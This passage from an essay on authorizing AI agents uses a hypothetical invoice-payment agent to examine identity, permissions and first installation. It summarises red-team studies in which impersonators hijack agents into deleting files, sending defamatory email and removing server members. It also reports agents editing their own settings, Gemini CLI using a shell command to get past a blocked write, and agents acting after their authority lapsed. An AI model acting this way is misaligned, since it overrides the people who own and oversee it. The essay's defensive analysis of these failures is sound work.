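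The channels differed mostly in what the agent remembered, because the identifier that exposed him in the first would also have exposed him in the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent identifier into the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel, but they add that this works only within Discord. An agent that also takes instructions by email and telephone needs an equivalent for each, and an email address is much easier to fake than a Discord identifier.

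In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to make the agent send a defamatory accusation about a fictitious man to its whole mailing list. The message came from the agent's real account, so checking the sender would have reassured the recipients.

#### Rules that somebody else could edit

Another researcher persuaded an agent he did not own to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He later added special days with their own rules and a list of banned members. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server, and sent the link to another agent without being asked.

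The harmful instructions came from a document the agent had already accepted, so the agent needed to know who could change that document as well as who was speaking. Priya's company runs the same risk with its staff directory.

#### Attempts that failed

The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One dismissed fake system messages and more than a dozen versions of a false claim to be an administrator, saying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Agents refused to forge a sender's address or alter stored emails. One of the two Claude agents refused a researcher's request that the other then carried out. The agent that had refused warned the other, which agreed to be more careful with that researcher.

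#### What follows from cases without rates

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail. A single success proves that an impostor can take over an agent set up like this one, but the success rate could be one in three or one in three thousand. Several researchers had posed as the owner and failed before one found the private-channel route, and the paper does not record every failed attempt.

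The cases are also not enough to rank the two models. The agent that accepted the false owner ran on Kimi, and the agents that later rejected a story about a stolen account ran on Claude. But they faced different tricks, and the Claude agents ran file commands for a stranger. The software was still at an early stage.

Knowing that this failure can happen is still quite informative for a company choosing a design. If a free afternoon and a changed display name can be enough to take control of an agent, the company should not rely only on the model's impression of who is speaking to keep strangers out of its bank account. How much to spend on a better safeguard depends on the failure rate, which the study can't establish.

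Shapira and colleagues also argue that no fix will make a language model reliably authenticate instructions, because it takes in instructions and data as one stream of tokens (short pieces of text), which makes the two "fundamentally indistinguishable". They conclude that this is a problem for proposals such as law-following AI, since an agent may need to know whom it is acting for before it can tell whether an act is lawful.

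"Indistinguishable" seems too strong. The labels in OpenAI's message format mark where text came from, developers train models to respect such labels, and the agents in the study recognized the fake ones. But training produces a tendency, which a new kind of message may defeat, whereas the bank's software rejects every bad signature for the same reason. Even if a model respected the labels perfectly, they would not identify who was typing.

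### When only the label changes

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does report rates, though for a different kind of identity. Its test, TRUSTFORK, covers agents that supervise other agents. The supervising agent, called an *orchestrator*, hands parts of a job to subagents and decides whose answer to act on. It sees a label for each subagent, which might give the name of its model, say whether that model is a top or a cheaper version, or say whether it belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator.

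Mao and colleagues started with 30 scenarios in which something could go wrong, such as a cache-cleaning tool that really deletes every cache directory. They made 63 versions of each, for a total of 1,890 tasks. In every task, one of the four subagents has a risky goal, such as following an attacker's instructions, and the other three serve the user. The subagents' labels may be hidden, true or swapped. Swapping a label doesn't change the model behind it, so if the swap changes which subagents the orchestrator trusts, the label should be the cause.

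They ran the tasks on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and subagents. This gave 27,826 valid runs.

When the labels for model family were swapped, orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's answer nearly three times as often. When orchestrators had to consult all four subagents, a safer answer was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time, so they often went with the wrong answer even after asking everyone.

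In runs where another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky answer 72.0% of the time, on average across the systems. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100% and tended to be highest in the systems that did the least harm overall. A company that looked only at final harm would have picked Kimi-K3 as the safest system, because it had the lowest score, but its rate was 92.0%.

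The 72.0% figure calls for some caution because open contradiction was rare. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, less than 3% of the total, so the rates for single systems may be based on only a few dozen runs each. Another language model did the scoring. On 96 runs that experts also scored, its agreement with them on this measure was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is decent but leaves room for error. The paper's side-by-side examples change both the label and the set of subagents, so they illustrate the effect but don't isolate it.

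Of the three defences Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Making the orchestrator verify before acting helped only when the harness returned enough evidence for it to check.

These results don't measure how often an agent would mistake a stranger for Priya, because the labels named models, not people. They do suggest that a model may keep relying on a label after evidence contradicts it, and that removing an unverified label works better than expecting the model to discount it. For the invoice agent, the company could strip display names from incoming messages and show the model only a sender that the company's mail system has confirmed.

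### The locked-out owner

In one of the failed attacks in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed the two Claude agents from his own address, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents rightly rejected his claim, but their way of checking it was flawed. They asked the owner's Discord account and accepted the reply that it was still their creator as proof, although an impostor controlling the account could have sent the same reply.

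The agents were right that nobody had stolen the account, but the reply was not evidence of that. If an agent puts the chance of theft at 5% before it asks, the chance is still 5% after it hears "yes, it's me", because the real owner and a thief would both almost certainly give that answer. The agents also treated their agreement with each other as reassurance, although both were relying on the same account.

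The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. One agent replied that accepting these would let him define what counted as proof. That is a good reason to reject a stranger's evidence, but the agent would also have rejected the real owner if the story had been true.

Suppose a thief takes over Priya's work account and tells the invoice agent to pay a new supplier. Priya writes from her private address to tell it to stop. If the agent trusts only the work account, it will obey the thief and ignore Priya. But if it accepts instructions from a private address like hers, anyone with a free email account and a plausible story can impersonate her. Making the agent more or less suspicious reduces one risk but increases the other.

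Better evidence can reduce both. The company could register a second means of proof before anything goes wrong, such as a security key in the office safe or a colleague authorized to vouch for Priya in person. The second means should be something a thief wouldn't get by taking over her account, so a recovery code sent to her work email would be useless.

The company can also demand less proof for stopping than for acting, much as Microsoft lets an agent's sponsor disable it but not restart it. A plausible report that Priya's account has been stolen might be enough to hold payments to new suppliers until the finance director has looked into it, but never enough to send a payment. Pranksters could then delay some payments, but that seems acceptable if the hold covers only new or changed bank accounts and lasts a few hours.

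### Person rules, role rules and a check outside the model

The two kinds of rule fail in different places when people lie to the agent.

| Event | "Obey Priya" | "Obey the accounts-payable manager" |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger uses Priya's name | The agent must match the sender to one stored account | The agent must do the same, and also look up who has the job |
| Daniel writes that he is the new manager | The agent should refuse, even if it is true | The staff directory settles it, if it is up to date |
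| A thief takes over Priya's account | The thief directs the agent until the company blocks the account or changes the agent's settings | The thief directs the agent until the company blocks the account or lists a stand-in |
| Somebody tampers with the staff directory | Nothing happens | The culprit can choose whom the agent obeys |

If the model has to check who is entitled to instruct it, attaching authority to a person is safer than attaching it to a role. Comparing a sender's identifier with one stored value is a small task, and an agent in *Agents of Chaos* managed it at least once. The model can't recognise a role from a conversation at all, because no message contains evidence of who holds a job today, and Daniel and a fraudster would both write "I'm the new manager".

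The balance changes if ordinary software does the checking before the model sees the message. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The sender logs in to the company's login provider, and the software records which account the message came from.
2. The software looks up in the staff directory whether that account's owner is currently the accounts-payable manager.
3. It passes the message to the model as an instruction if so, and otherwise as information without authority.
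4. When the agent tries to use a tool, the software checks again that the person it is acting for may do so.

Looking up a role now takes one extra query, which is worth it because Daniel can take over without anyone editing the agent's settings. Recovery is also easier. If Priya loses her account, the company can make Tomás the acting manager within minutes, and the agent never has to judge whether her story is true. A private individual whose agent obeys only her own account has no HR department to help her, so she needs a second means of proof far more than Priya does.

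Such a check would have stopped the false owner in *Agents of Chaos* in every channel, because the software would have compared identifiers each time without needing to remember the earlier conversation. The fourth step would have protected the 124 email records even if the model had tried to comply, because the researcher had no right to read them. It would not have dealt with the shared "constitution" unless the software also controlled who could edit documents that the agent treats as rules.

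It also moves some of the risk to other people. A fraudster who can't persuade the agent that he is Priya may phone the IT help desk and persuade an employee to reset her password. Companies have more experience with that problem and can insist on seeing her in person, but some risk remains.

Checking the sender also doesn't show which words in a genuine message are the sender's own. Suppose the real Priya forwards a supplier's email with the note "please deal with this", and the email asks for all future payments to go to a new account. The login is hers, she holds the job, and the software passes her message on as an instruction. Under the new Model Spec, the model still has to treat the supplier's text as a quotation and stop before acting on the changed bank details. The company can back this up by having somebody ring the supplier on the number already on file.

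## Whether permission survives a change to the agent

So far, the people around the invoice agent have changed while the agent stayed the same, but agents change too. Suppose Priya tests the agent in March, reads its instructions, checks its list of tools, and approves it for payments up to $10,000. By September the model provider has released a new version, an engineer has added a tool for updating suppliers' bank details, and the agent has saved several hundred notes. It logs in to the bank under the same account name, and the bank still accepts its payments.

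It is unclear what Priya authorised in March. If she approved the account, regardless of what runs behind it, anyone who can change the agent can use her approval for something she has never seen. If she approved only the exact configuration in front of her, her approval ended with the first edit. She probably meant to approve the agent and any later version similar enough to it, without having considered how similar is enough.

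### The parts of a configuration and who can change them

| Part | Example | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A numbered version of a commercial language model | The model provider, and the deployer by choosing another |
| Harness | The program that runs the model's tool calls | Its developer, through updates, and the deployer |
| Instructions | "Pay only suppliers on the approved list" | The deployer, and the agent if it can edit the file |
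| Tools | Mail, purchase orders, bank payments | The deployer, and each tool's supplier |
| Credentials and limits | $10,000 per payment | The deployer and the bank |
| List of those it obeys | The accounts-payable manager | The deployer, and whoever edits the staff directory |
| Memory | "Harlow Packaging always sends its invoice twice" | The agent, often because of something a user or supplier wrote |

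OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, keeps several of these parts in ordinary text files. As OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* explains, each agent has a folder called a workspace, which can contain:

- AGENTS.md, the operating instructions, which the software loads at the start of every session
- SOUL.md, the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, also loaded every session
- USER.md, the user's standing preferences
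- MEMORY.md, lasting facts and decisions, with daily notes in separate files
- a skills folder, whose contents take precedence over skills of the same name installed elsewhere.

The main settings file, the credentials and the session records are in a different folder. AGENTS.md has a section about tools, but it is only guidance, so deleting "bank payments" from it would not stop the agent from making them.

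The agent's file tools work in the workspace that holds its instructions, so it can rewrite them before it next reads them. This is partly deliberate. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that continuously adapt by installing tools, fixing bugs and documenting what they learn. The false owner in *Agents of Chaos* used the same freedom to have an agent delete its own files.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems. An operating system runs at the processor's most privileged level, called ring 0, and keeps ordinary programs at a lower level so that they can't rewrite the rules that restrict them. Li and colleagues looked in current agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found that 11 work in essentially the same way and 65, mostly protections, have no counterpart. By default, whatever the model writes runs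 with the user's full authority.

They also tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In the most permissive mode, all three edited their own settings files in every run. Notes that an agent wrote to its memory files in one session became part of the model's input in the next. In four of five runs, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked a write outside the workspace, and the model then wrote the file with a shell command instead.

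These experiments show that the settings files are writable, but not that the programs then follow the new settings. Most of the 116 verdicts rest on Li and colleagues' own analysis of documentation and design. A company can also restrict an invoice agent much more tightly than a programmer's assistant. Still, a company should check whether its agent can edit its own configuration.

### Five changes, from a typo to a second copy

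The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether Priya's approval should survive it. Correcting "recieve" to "receive" in the instructions changes nothing she cared about, but adding a single character can raise a limit from $1,000 to $10,000. It would be sensible for a second person to confirm that an edit described as a typo fix changes nothing else.

A new tool for looking up exchange rates doesn't let the agent pay anyone it couldn't pay before. The tool for updating bank details is different, because Priya approved an agent that could pay only into accounts somebody else had entered. Her approval should lapse when the engineer adds this tool, even for routine payments, because any of them could now go to a different account.

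The agent adds memory entries too often for anyone to approve each one. Most are harmless, but a note that "Harlow Packaging has moved to another bank" could redirect a payment just as the new tool could. The company would do better to keep the approval in force and limit what a note can affect. For example, the payment software could take account numbers only from the supplier file and ignore any in the agent's memory.

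A new model version could change any decision the agent makes, even though the instructions and tools stay the same. It may read invoices more accurately and also be easier to fool with a forged one. Priya's tests in March are weak evidence of how the new version will behave, so the agent should go back to preparing payments for a human to release until somebody has repeated those tests.

A copy running elsewhere may be identical to the original. OpenClaw's users can move an agent to another machine by copying its workspace, without repeating the set-up, although they have to transfer the credentials separately. If a copy of the invoice agent also gets the bank credential, and the software counts each copy's spending separately, a $30,000 daily limit becomes $60,000. Priya approved one agent, so the copy should either share the original's limits or need its own approval.

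### Binding permission to an exact fingerprint

A company could avoid these judgments by letting every change end the permission. Software would compute a fingerprint of the configuration, a short code that changes if any character does, and tie the agent's credentials to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests including the instructions, the model's identifier, the list of tools and the memory. After any change, the credentials would stop working until somebody approved the new configuration. (Detecting the change reliably may require attestation.)

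This rule is simple but takes a lot of reviewers' time. If a company has 200 agents and each changes five times a month, someone has to approve 1,000 changes a month. At ten minutes each, that is about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Nearly all the changes will be trivial, so the reviewer will probably start approving them by reflex. If the fingerprint includes memory, the agent also loses its permission whenever it saves a note.

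Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a narrower fingerprint as part of a certificate that covers the model and the tools but not the agent's memory. A person or organisation has to re-authorise any change to the model or tools. In a test with five agents making real calls to Claude models, Zhou's system detected all seven staged attacks, including the replacement of the certified model with a smaller one. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs and added about 10 milliseconds to a one-minute job. The system was designed to detect the attacks Zhou staged, so the test mainly shows that it works as intended.

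For an agent with ten tools that are updated weekly, Zhou estimates about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than 100 microseconds, and calls this negligible. That is only computing time, and a human decision takes much longer. Zhou reduces the burden with certificates that renew automatically and cover a range of tool versions. Approving a range in advance can be reasonable, but the permission is then no longer tied to the exact configuration that somebody reviewed.

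For a closed-source tool, Zhou's fingerprint covers only the public description, so the supplier can change the program behind it without affecting the certificate. Zhou proposes looking for such changes by rerunning recorded requests and comparing the answers, but this can miss a change that affects only rare cases. A file can also stay the same while something it relies on changes. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes Zhu and Wang's remedy, which binds the permission for a skill to everything the skill depends on and checks those dependencies again when the agent uses the skill.

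Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026), in *ICAN-Deploy*, choose nearly the opposite fingerprint. They work on robots in regulated settings, where they consider recertifying a robot for every trial update prohibitive. Their fingerprint includes the names of a robot's abilities, such as "grasp", but not the version numbers. It stayed the same through 100 upgrade cycles on a simulated robot arm, as its design guarantees. The certificate therefore remains valid even if an update greatly changes how the robot grasps things.

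The table applies three fingerprints to the invoice agent.

| Change | Whole configuration | Zhou | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in the instructions | Lapses | Survives | Lapses |
| New tool | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| New version of an existing tool | Lapses | Lapses, unless the certificate covers a range | Survives |
| New memory entry | Lapses | Survives | Survives |
| New model version | Lapses | Lapses | Survives, unless it counts as a new runtime version |
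| Copy running elsewhere | Survives | Survives if the copy has the private key | Survives |

Somebody could rewrite the agent's instructions under Zhou's rule, or replace the whole program behind the payment tool under Qin and colleagues' rule, without ending the permission. None of the fingerprints reliably stops the copy, because a fingerprint identifies a configuration, not how many programs are running it.

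A company can instead list in advance the changes that end an approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives each approval an expiry date and such a list. The list includes new actions with more serious consequences, the removal of a critical control, and any model or harness change that can alter tested behaviour. Somebody still has to judge whether a particular model change can alter tested behaviour.

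*Anumati* (2026), a system for recording agents' consent to other parties' policies, also requires fresh consent when the human principal changes. If Daniel replaced Priya, the agent would have to consent again even if it hadn't changed. A company that ties authority to a role would want to omit this requirement.

### A fixed ceiling with earned authority beneath it

A fingerprint treats two questions as one: whether a permission survives a change, and how much the agent may do under it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, answer them separately. Each grant has a *transition envelope*, which lists the kinds of change it can survive, and an *effect ceiling*, the most it can ever allow. Beneath the ceiling, the agent's active authority can shrink at any time but can grow only under conditions fixed in the grant. Whatever the software proposes, this rule applies:

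> active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

For the invoice agent, the ceiling might be $10,000 per payment. The agent's limit starts at $2,000 and rises to $5,000 after three months without an error. If the software later proposes a limit of $15,000, the agent gets $10,000, and only a new grant can raise that ceiling. The envelope might include corrected typos and new notes but exclude new models. When the provider changes the model, the agent can't make even a $50 payment until somebody renews the grant.

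If four in five changes fell within the envelope, the 1,000 monthly approvals would drop to 200, and a reviewer might actually read them. The company would still need a reliable way to tell which changes fell within it.

The ceiling matters because an agent can influence its own record. It could go three months without an error by paying the easy invoices and passing the rest to Tomás. Zhang and Zhang therefore let such a record affect how much authority the agent has beneath the ceiling, but never the ceiling itself. To guarantee a limit tighter than the ceiling, the company would need evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an outside audit or a new human signature.

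They prove that no change to the agent can take its effects past the ceiling, because an action's real effects fall within what the agent requested, the request falls within its active authority, and that authority falls within the ceiling. The proof's assumptions are hard to meet. A monitor must check every protected action, never underestimate what an action will do, and be out of the agent's reach. Any authority the agent delegates must also stay within the ceiling. The coding agents that Li and colleagues tested would not meet these assumptions in their permissive modes, since a shell command could bypass the file tool's check.

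A permission can also become outdated when the agent has not changed. Zhang and Zhang's example is a coding agent that moves from testing software to publishing it, where its actions have more serious consequences. The same would be true of the invoice agent if it moved from drafting payments to sending them. Neither move would change the agent's fingerprint, so the grant should specify which stage of the work it covers.

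Zhang and Zhang present a formal model. They have not measured how often permissions outlive the agents they were meant for, or how often an envelope would stop an agent needlessly. They also don't say how to choose the ceiling. If Priya sets it too high, it protects very little, but if she sets it too low, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

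*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever something relevant changes. The system selects the evidence that is still valid and applies to current conditions, works out which claims about the agent that evidence supports, and uses the company's policy to turn those claims into limits. The agent's authority can never exceed a ceiling set by the principal.

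Valid evidence may not apply to a new situation. Suppose Priya tested the agent on 300 domestic invoices. The results are still a genuine record, but they don't show how the agent handles foreign invoices, or how a new model handles any invoices. The system might require human approval for foreign invoices and leave the domestic limit unchanged. In Shajari's own example, a severe market disruption makes earlier tests a less reliable guide to how a trading agent will behave, so the system reduces the agent's authority even though the agent hasn't changed.

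Each change in authority advances a counter called the *authority epoch*. If the system approves an order in epoch 41 and the agent's limits change before the order goes out, the final check rejects the order because the current epoch is 42.

Ordinary software should check whether an agent's permission still holds, because agents often don't notice that their authority has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents whose authority changed mid-task without any signal to them. The agents' tools could have revealed 14 of the changes, but a GPT model still completed the task through an unauthorised action in 8 of those cases, and a Gemma model did so in 13. A protected route that rechecked authority at the moment of writing refused no legitimate writes.

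With Shajari's approach, the company spends less effort on approvals and more on testing. Somebody has to keep the tests current and record which limits depend on them. If nobody records that the $10,000 limit depends on the old model's ability to spot forged invoices, the limit will stay in place when the model changes.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) suggests saving some of this work by running a lightweight check after each change to the available tools and repeating the full evaluation only if the results have drifted past a threshold. When the pool grew from 300 tools to 1,300 with harmless additions, one certified score fell only from 0.19 to 0.17. This suggests that many changes would not need the full evaluation, although a single harmful tool could matter far more than a thousand harmless ones.

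Shajari tested the system only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker and does not claim the results apply to other fields. No study here compares a fingerprint, a ceiling and continuous evidence on the same agents, so a company has to choose largely by how much work each takes. For a single invoice agent, a fingerprint that leaves out memory is probably best, because five approvals a month take less than an hour and nobody has to predict which changes will matter. For 200 agents, a ceiling and an envelope are more realistic. Continuous evidence seems worth the effort mainly where conditions change faster than people can review them, as in trading.

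### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats changing agents as a legal problem. It opens with a story in which a man lets an agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and together they connect his home to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible or even how many there were.

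Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. *Thin identity* connects each action to a responsible human. *Thick identity* identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law could deter it, for example by taking its money. They think thin identity is not enough because agents make many decisions that no human reviews.

To provide both, they propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. The owner would give this certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to others.

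This would largely settle who is responsible after an agent has changed. If an A-corp ran the invoice agent, a supplier could still sue the A-corp after the agent's model changed, much as a supplier can sue a company whose staff have all left. Two copies acting under one certificate would count as one A-corp, and its human owners would be on record.

The A-corp proposal would not settle whether Priya's approval survives the change. A new model that receives the old one's certificate could act for the A-corp immediately, even if no one had tested it. Arbel and colleagues expect managing AIs to be careful about whom they give power to, because an AI with different goals could waste the A-corp's money, and they expect badly run A-corps to fail. No A-corps exist yet to test this prediction, and even if it is right in the long run, suppliers and customers would bear some of the losses from failed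 A-corps. Arbel and colleagues also think voluntary adoption would be insufficient, so the proposal depends on new legislation.

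## Who may install the first configuration

The invoice agent's payment limit and the list of people it obeys have no effect until somebody enters them. At first installation, the software has no list of administrators to check against, so it can't distinguish a proper installation from a takeover.

### The regress

The difficulty can be put as an argument:

1. A configuration is legitimate only if someone with the authority to install it did so.
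2. Only an earlier configuration can give someone that authority.
3. No configuration comes before the first.
4. **Therefore** nobody had the authority to install the first configuration, and it is not legitimate.

No later configuration would be legitimate either, since each gets its authority from the one before. But companies install software legitimately all the time, so at least one premise must be false. The second premise is the most likely to be false. Priya's company had directors, bylaws and employment contracts long before it had an agent, and these can give someone the right to install one.

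The argument does support the weaker conclusion that a system can't authorise its own first configuration. A statement in a settings file that the consultant was entitled to install it is no evidence that he was, because he wrote the file. More elaborate rules have the same problem. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy language in which a rule can name the authority whose signed credentials count. Such a rule might let an agent export regulated data only with a credential from the company's compliance office. Nobody else could issue a valid credential, but whoever wrote the rule chose the compliance office as the issuer.

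The authority to install the first configuration could come from a board decision, the vendor's default settings, being the first to configure the agent, several people acting together, or others' later approval of a temporary installer's work. Installing the invoice agent could go wrong in at least three ways. The consultant might add his own address to the list of people the agent obeys. An attacker might reach the set-up page before the company does. Or someone might have broken into the vendor's systems and altered the agent before delivery.

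### A decision by the board

If the directors resolve that the finance director may install the agent, they reject the second premise. Their power comes from company law and the bylaws, which would exist without the agent. A human clerk's authority to pay an invoice comes from the same sources. One can ask what gives the law its authority, but a company doesn't have to answer that to operate.

The resolution is useful against a dishonest consultant if it is specific. Suppose it says that the agent may pay approved invoices up to $10,000 and must obey the accounts-payable manager. Anyone can then compare the agent's settings with the resolution and see that the consultant's address doesn't belong in the settings. A resolution that "management may deploy AI tools" is too vague for a reviewer to check the settings against.

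Requiring a board resolution does little to stop an attacker, because the set-up page can't check whether the board approved the person using it. An attacker who completes the set-up would have permission to run the agent without the authority to do so. If the vendor's software is compromised, the program may not follow the settings even if they match the resolution.

### The vendor's default

An agent that arrives already configured by its vendor is not an exception to the third premise, even though the vendor's configuration came before the company's. Somebody at the vendor installed that configuration, and the same argument applies to them. The vendor's contract with the company entitles it to choose the settings, so appealing to the vendor also relies on an outside authority.

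If the vendor ships the agent locked to the company's account by default, a stranger has no opportunity to claim it first. But the company must then rely completely on the vendor, which is where the consultant works in this example.

Under the safest default, the agent would obey nobody and have no access to the company's bank account, so a company that carelessly left the default in place would have an agent that does nothing. Someone must still be entitled to change the default.

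### Whoever arrives first

A system can also accept whoever claims it first, with or without authority. Stajano and Anderson's *The Resurrecting Duckling* works out such a rule for small wireless devices that have no permanent connection to a server that could identify their owner.

Stajano and Anderson's device takes as its owner the first party that sends it a secret key, much as a newly hatched duckling treats the first moving, noisy thing it sees as its mother. It obeys that owner until it "dies", which erases the key and leaves the device ready for another owner. For example, a thermometer dies when a doctor returns it to the bowl of disinfectant she took it from. Other devices could die after a fixed time. Some could die only when the owner orders it, which would make them less attractive to thieves.

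The rule is safer than it sounds, because Stajano and Anderson recommend passing the key by physical contact. The doctor touches the thermometer with her handheld computer, so it is clear which two devices are involved, and a stranger down the corridor can't give the thermometer a key before she does.

The invoice agent has no body, so its first owner cannot claim it by touching it. If it runs in a data centre and its set-up page is on the internet, anyone in the world might claim it first. The company could get some of the protection that physical contact provides by letting the first owner register only from a particular machine in its office, or by requiring a one-time code that the vendor hands to the finance director in person.

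An attacker who reaches a duckling first controls it for the rest of its life. But the real owner will probably find out soon, because the device refuses her key, and she can then have it reset. An agent that talks to everybody gives no such warning, because it would still answer the finance director normally after a stranger had added a line to its settings.

In case the owner loses the key, the model also lets someone else, such as the manufacturer, hold a master password that wipes the device. Without such a password, Priya's resignation could leave the company with an agent that nobody can reset. But whoever holds the password can wipe the agent and then claim it, so the company would be wise to keep the password itself.

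Stajano and Anderson suggest that some devices should have two "souls". In a thermometer, one holds the calibration, which only a technician can change and which survives each disinfection. The other holds the patient's data and the doctor's key, which each disinfection erases, and it must never influence the calibration. An invoice agent could work the same way. The finance director would set its payment limits, and a separate set of preferences would be deleted when the manager leaves.

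### First steps in real systems

A new OpenClaw agent starts much like the duckling. On the agent's first turn, OpenClaw puts starter files in its workspace, including BOOTSTRAP.md, a script for an opening conversation. The agent and the user settle on a name and personality for the agent, which records what it learns in the files that describe its identity, character and user. An earlier version of the script also had them discuss the agent's behavior and any boundaries. A copy of the script in OpenSkyNet's *BOOTSTRAP.md Template* suggests that the agent open with "Who am I? Who are you?"

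Nothing in the introductory conversation establishes whether the person answering is entitled to answer. The current script, OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*, calls the conversation "a ritual, not a gate" and tells the agent to finish any real work the user requests before introductions. The person who set up the machine is the real first installer, because they have by then chosen the model and provided credentials, and the conversation adds to that configuration.

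The conversation can also end before anyone has decided much. OpenClaw treats a workspace as configured once one of three files differs from its template or a memory folder exists, and then removes the script. A test message could trigger this if it leads the agent to save a note. For an agent that handles money, the company should write the files in advance and skip the conversation, which OpenClaw permits.

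Cloud services also give control to whoever arrives first, but through a more formal process. When somebody opens an account with AWS, the email address they register becomes the login for a "root user", who has nearly unlimited control and can appoint the first administrators. If the consultant opens the account with his own address, the company may have to prove to AWS that it owns the account. With Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, the standard set-up tool gives whoever runs it a certificate with full control of the new system. In both cases the company can protect itself by deciding beforehand who will do the set-up and, for AWS, which email address they will use.

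AAuth, a proposed protocol for agents' identities, separates arriving from taking control. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Bootstrap Guidance*, describes how an agent gets its first identity:

1. The agent creates its own signing key, which stays on the user's machine or in the browser.
2. It presents whatever evidence an *agent provider* requires, such as a user's logged-in account.
3. The provider issues a token that ties an identifier to the key.
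4. When the agent first contacts a *person server*, which represents a user, that server connects the agent to the user.

The first three steps give the agent no permission to use anything, so an attacker who enrols an agent first gains only an identity. Control begins at the person server. The procedure is different for an agent that someone hosts under their own domain. The owner enrols it by publishing its key, and control of the domain replaces a provider's checks.

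Version 01 of the guidance, dated 6 May 2026 and due to expire on 7 November, is an informational draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It replaced a stricter draft from April, Hardt's *AAuth Bootstrap* (2026), which would have required a consent screen during enrolment and tied each agent to exactly one person. The April draft left out the case in which a company's administrator authorises agents before any user arrives, because that requires the company and the vendor to trust each other already. Priya's company needs this arrangement, and the May version doesn't supply it either. Hardt also warns that a provider's statements about an agent are only as trustworthy as the provider, so they offer little assurance if somebody has broken into it.

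### Several people together

Requiring the finance director and the head of IT to install the agent jointly is consistent with all the premises. Somebody had to choose those two and decide that two were enough, so their authority still has to come from a board decision or something like it.

The requirement makes a dishonest installation harder. If two people each have an independent 20% chance of missing the consultant's extra line, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if both rely on a summary the consultant wrote, the chance is much closer to 20%. They should read the actual settings separately, and ideally one of them should have had no part in choosing the vendor.

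The agent also needs a way to identify the two reviewers, or an attacker can supply both approvals himself. The vendor could install both reviewers' keys before delivery. Threshold signatures, which require a set number of key-holders to sign, are one way to enforce the need for both approvals. A compromised vendor could still install different keys or show both reviewers a false screen.

### A provisional installer

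The last answer weakens the first premise so that authority can be granted after the act. The law of agency has long allowed this. If someone signs a contract in a company's name without authority, the company can later ratify the contract and is then bound by it.

The company could let the consultant install a configuration that lets the invoice agent pay only existing suppliers, up to $1,000 a day, and stops it after ten working days. If the finance director and Priya approve the settings before then, the agent gets its normal limits. If they don't, the company can lose at most $10,000 through the agent's payments.

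The installer must not be able to choose who ratifies his work. If the settings let "the administrator" confirm them and he is the administrator, ratification is worthless. The bank should enforce the temporary limit and the expiry, because a compromised agent could ignore limits in its own settings.

An expiry date also prevents a common problem, the gradual expansion of an agent's authority. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduce an agent as a cautious pilot, then gradually relax its confirmation requirements and raise its thresholds. Eventually, without anyone having decided it, the agent has the power of a high-risk system but still has the oversight of a pilot.

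The table compares the five answers for the invoice agent.

| Answer | Premise it rejects | Dishonest consultant | Attacker who arrives first | Compromised vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board decision | Second | A reviewer can spot departures from a specific resolution | No technical barrier | No protection |
| Vendor's default | Third, but only by moving the question to the vendor | Depends on the vendor's control of its staff | Strong, if the agent arrives locked to the company | No protection |
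| First to arrive | First | He wins if he is first | He wins, though the owner may notice | No protection |
| Several people | None | Strong, if they review separately | Strong, if the agent already has their keys | Little protection |
| Provisional installer | First, in part | Limits the loss until ratification | Limits the loss until ratification | Limits the loss, if the bank enforces it |

Priya's company can combine most of these. The directors decide who may install the agent and within what limits, the vendor delivers it with no access to the bank, two people review the settings, and the bank keeps the limit low for the first ten days. An agent that sorts one person's holiday photographs doesn't need this much process and can reasonably obey whoever switches it on.

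### Naming the installer as a person or a role

The directors could authorise the finance director by name or by title. The title works well in a resolution because her successor can install the configuration without another board meeting if she leaves the week before, and people at the company know who holds the post.

The agent's software can't use roles to authorize the first installation, because UA, the list that assigns users to roles, is still empty. Nobody holds a role, so nobody may install anything. Nobody can add the first entry to UA either, because assigning roles is itself a permission that requires a role.

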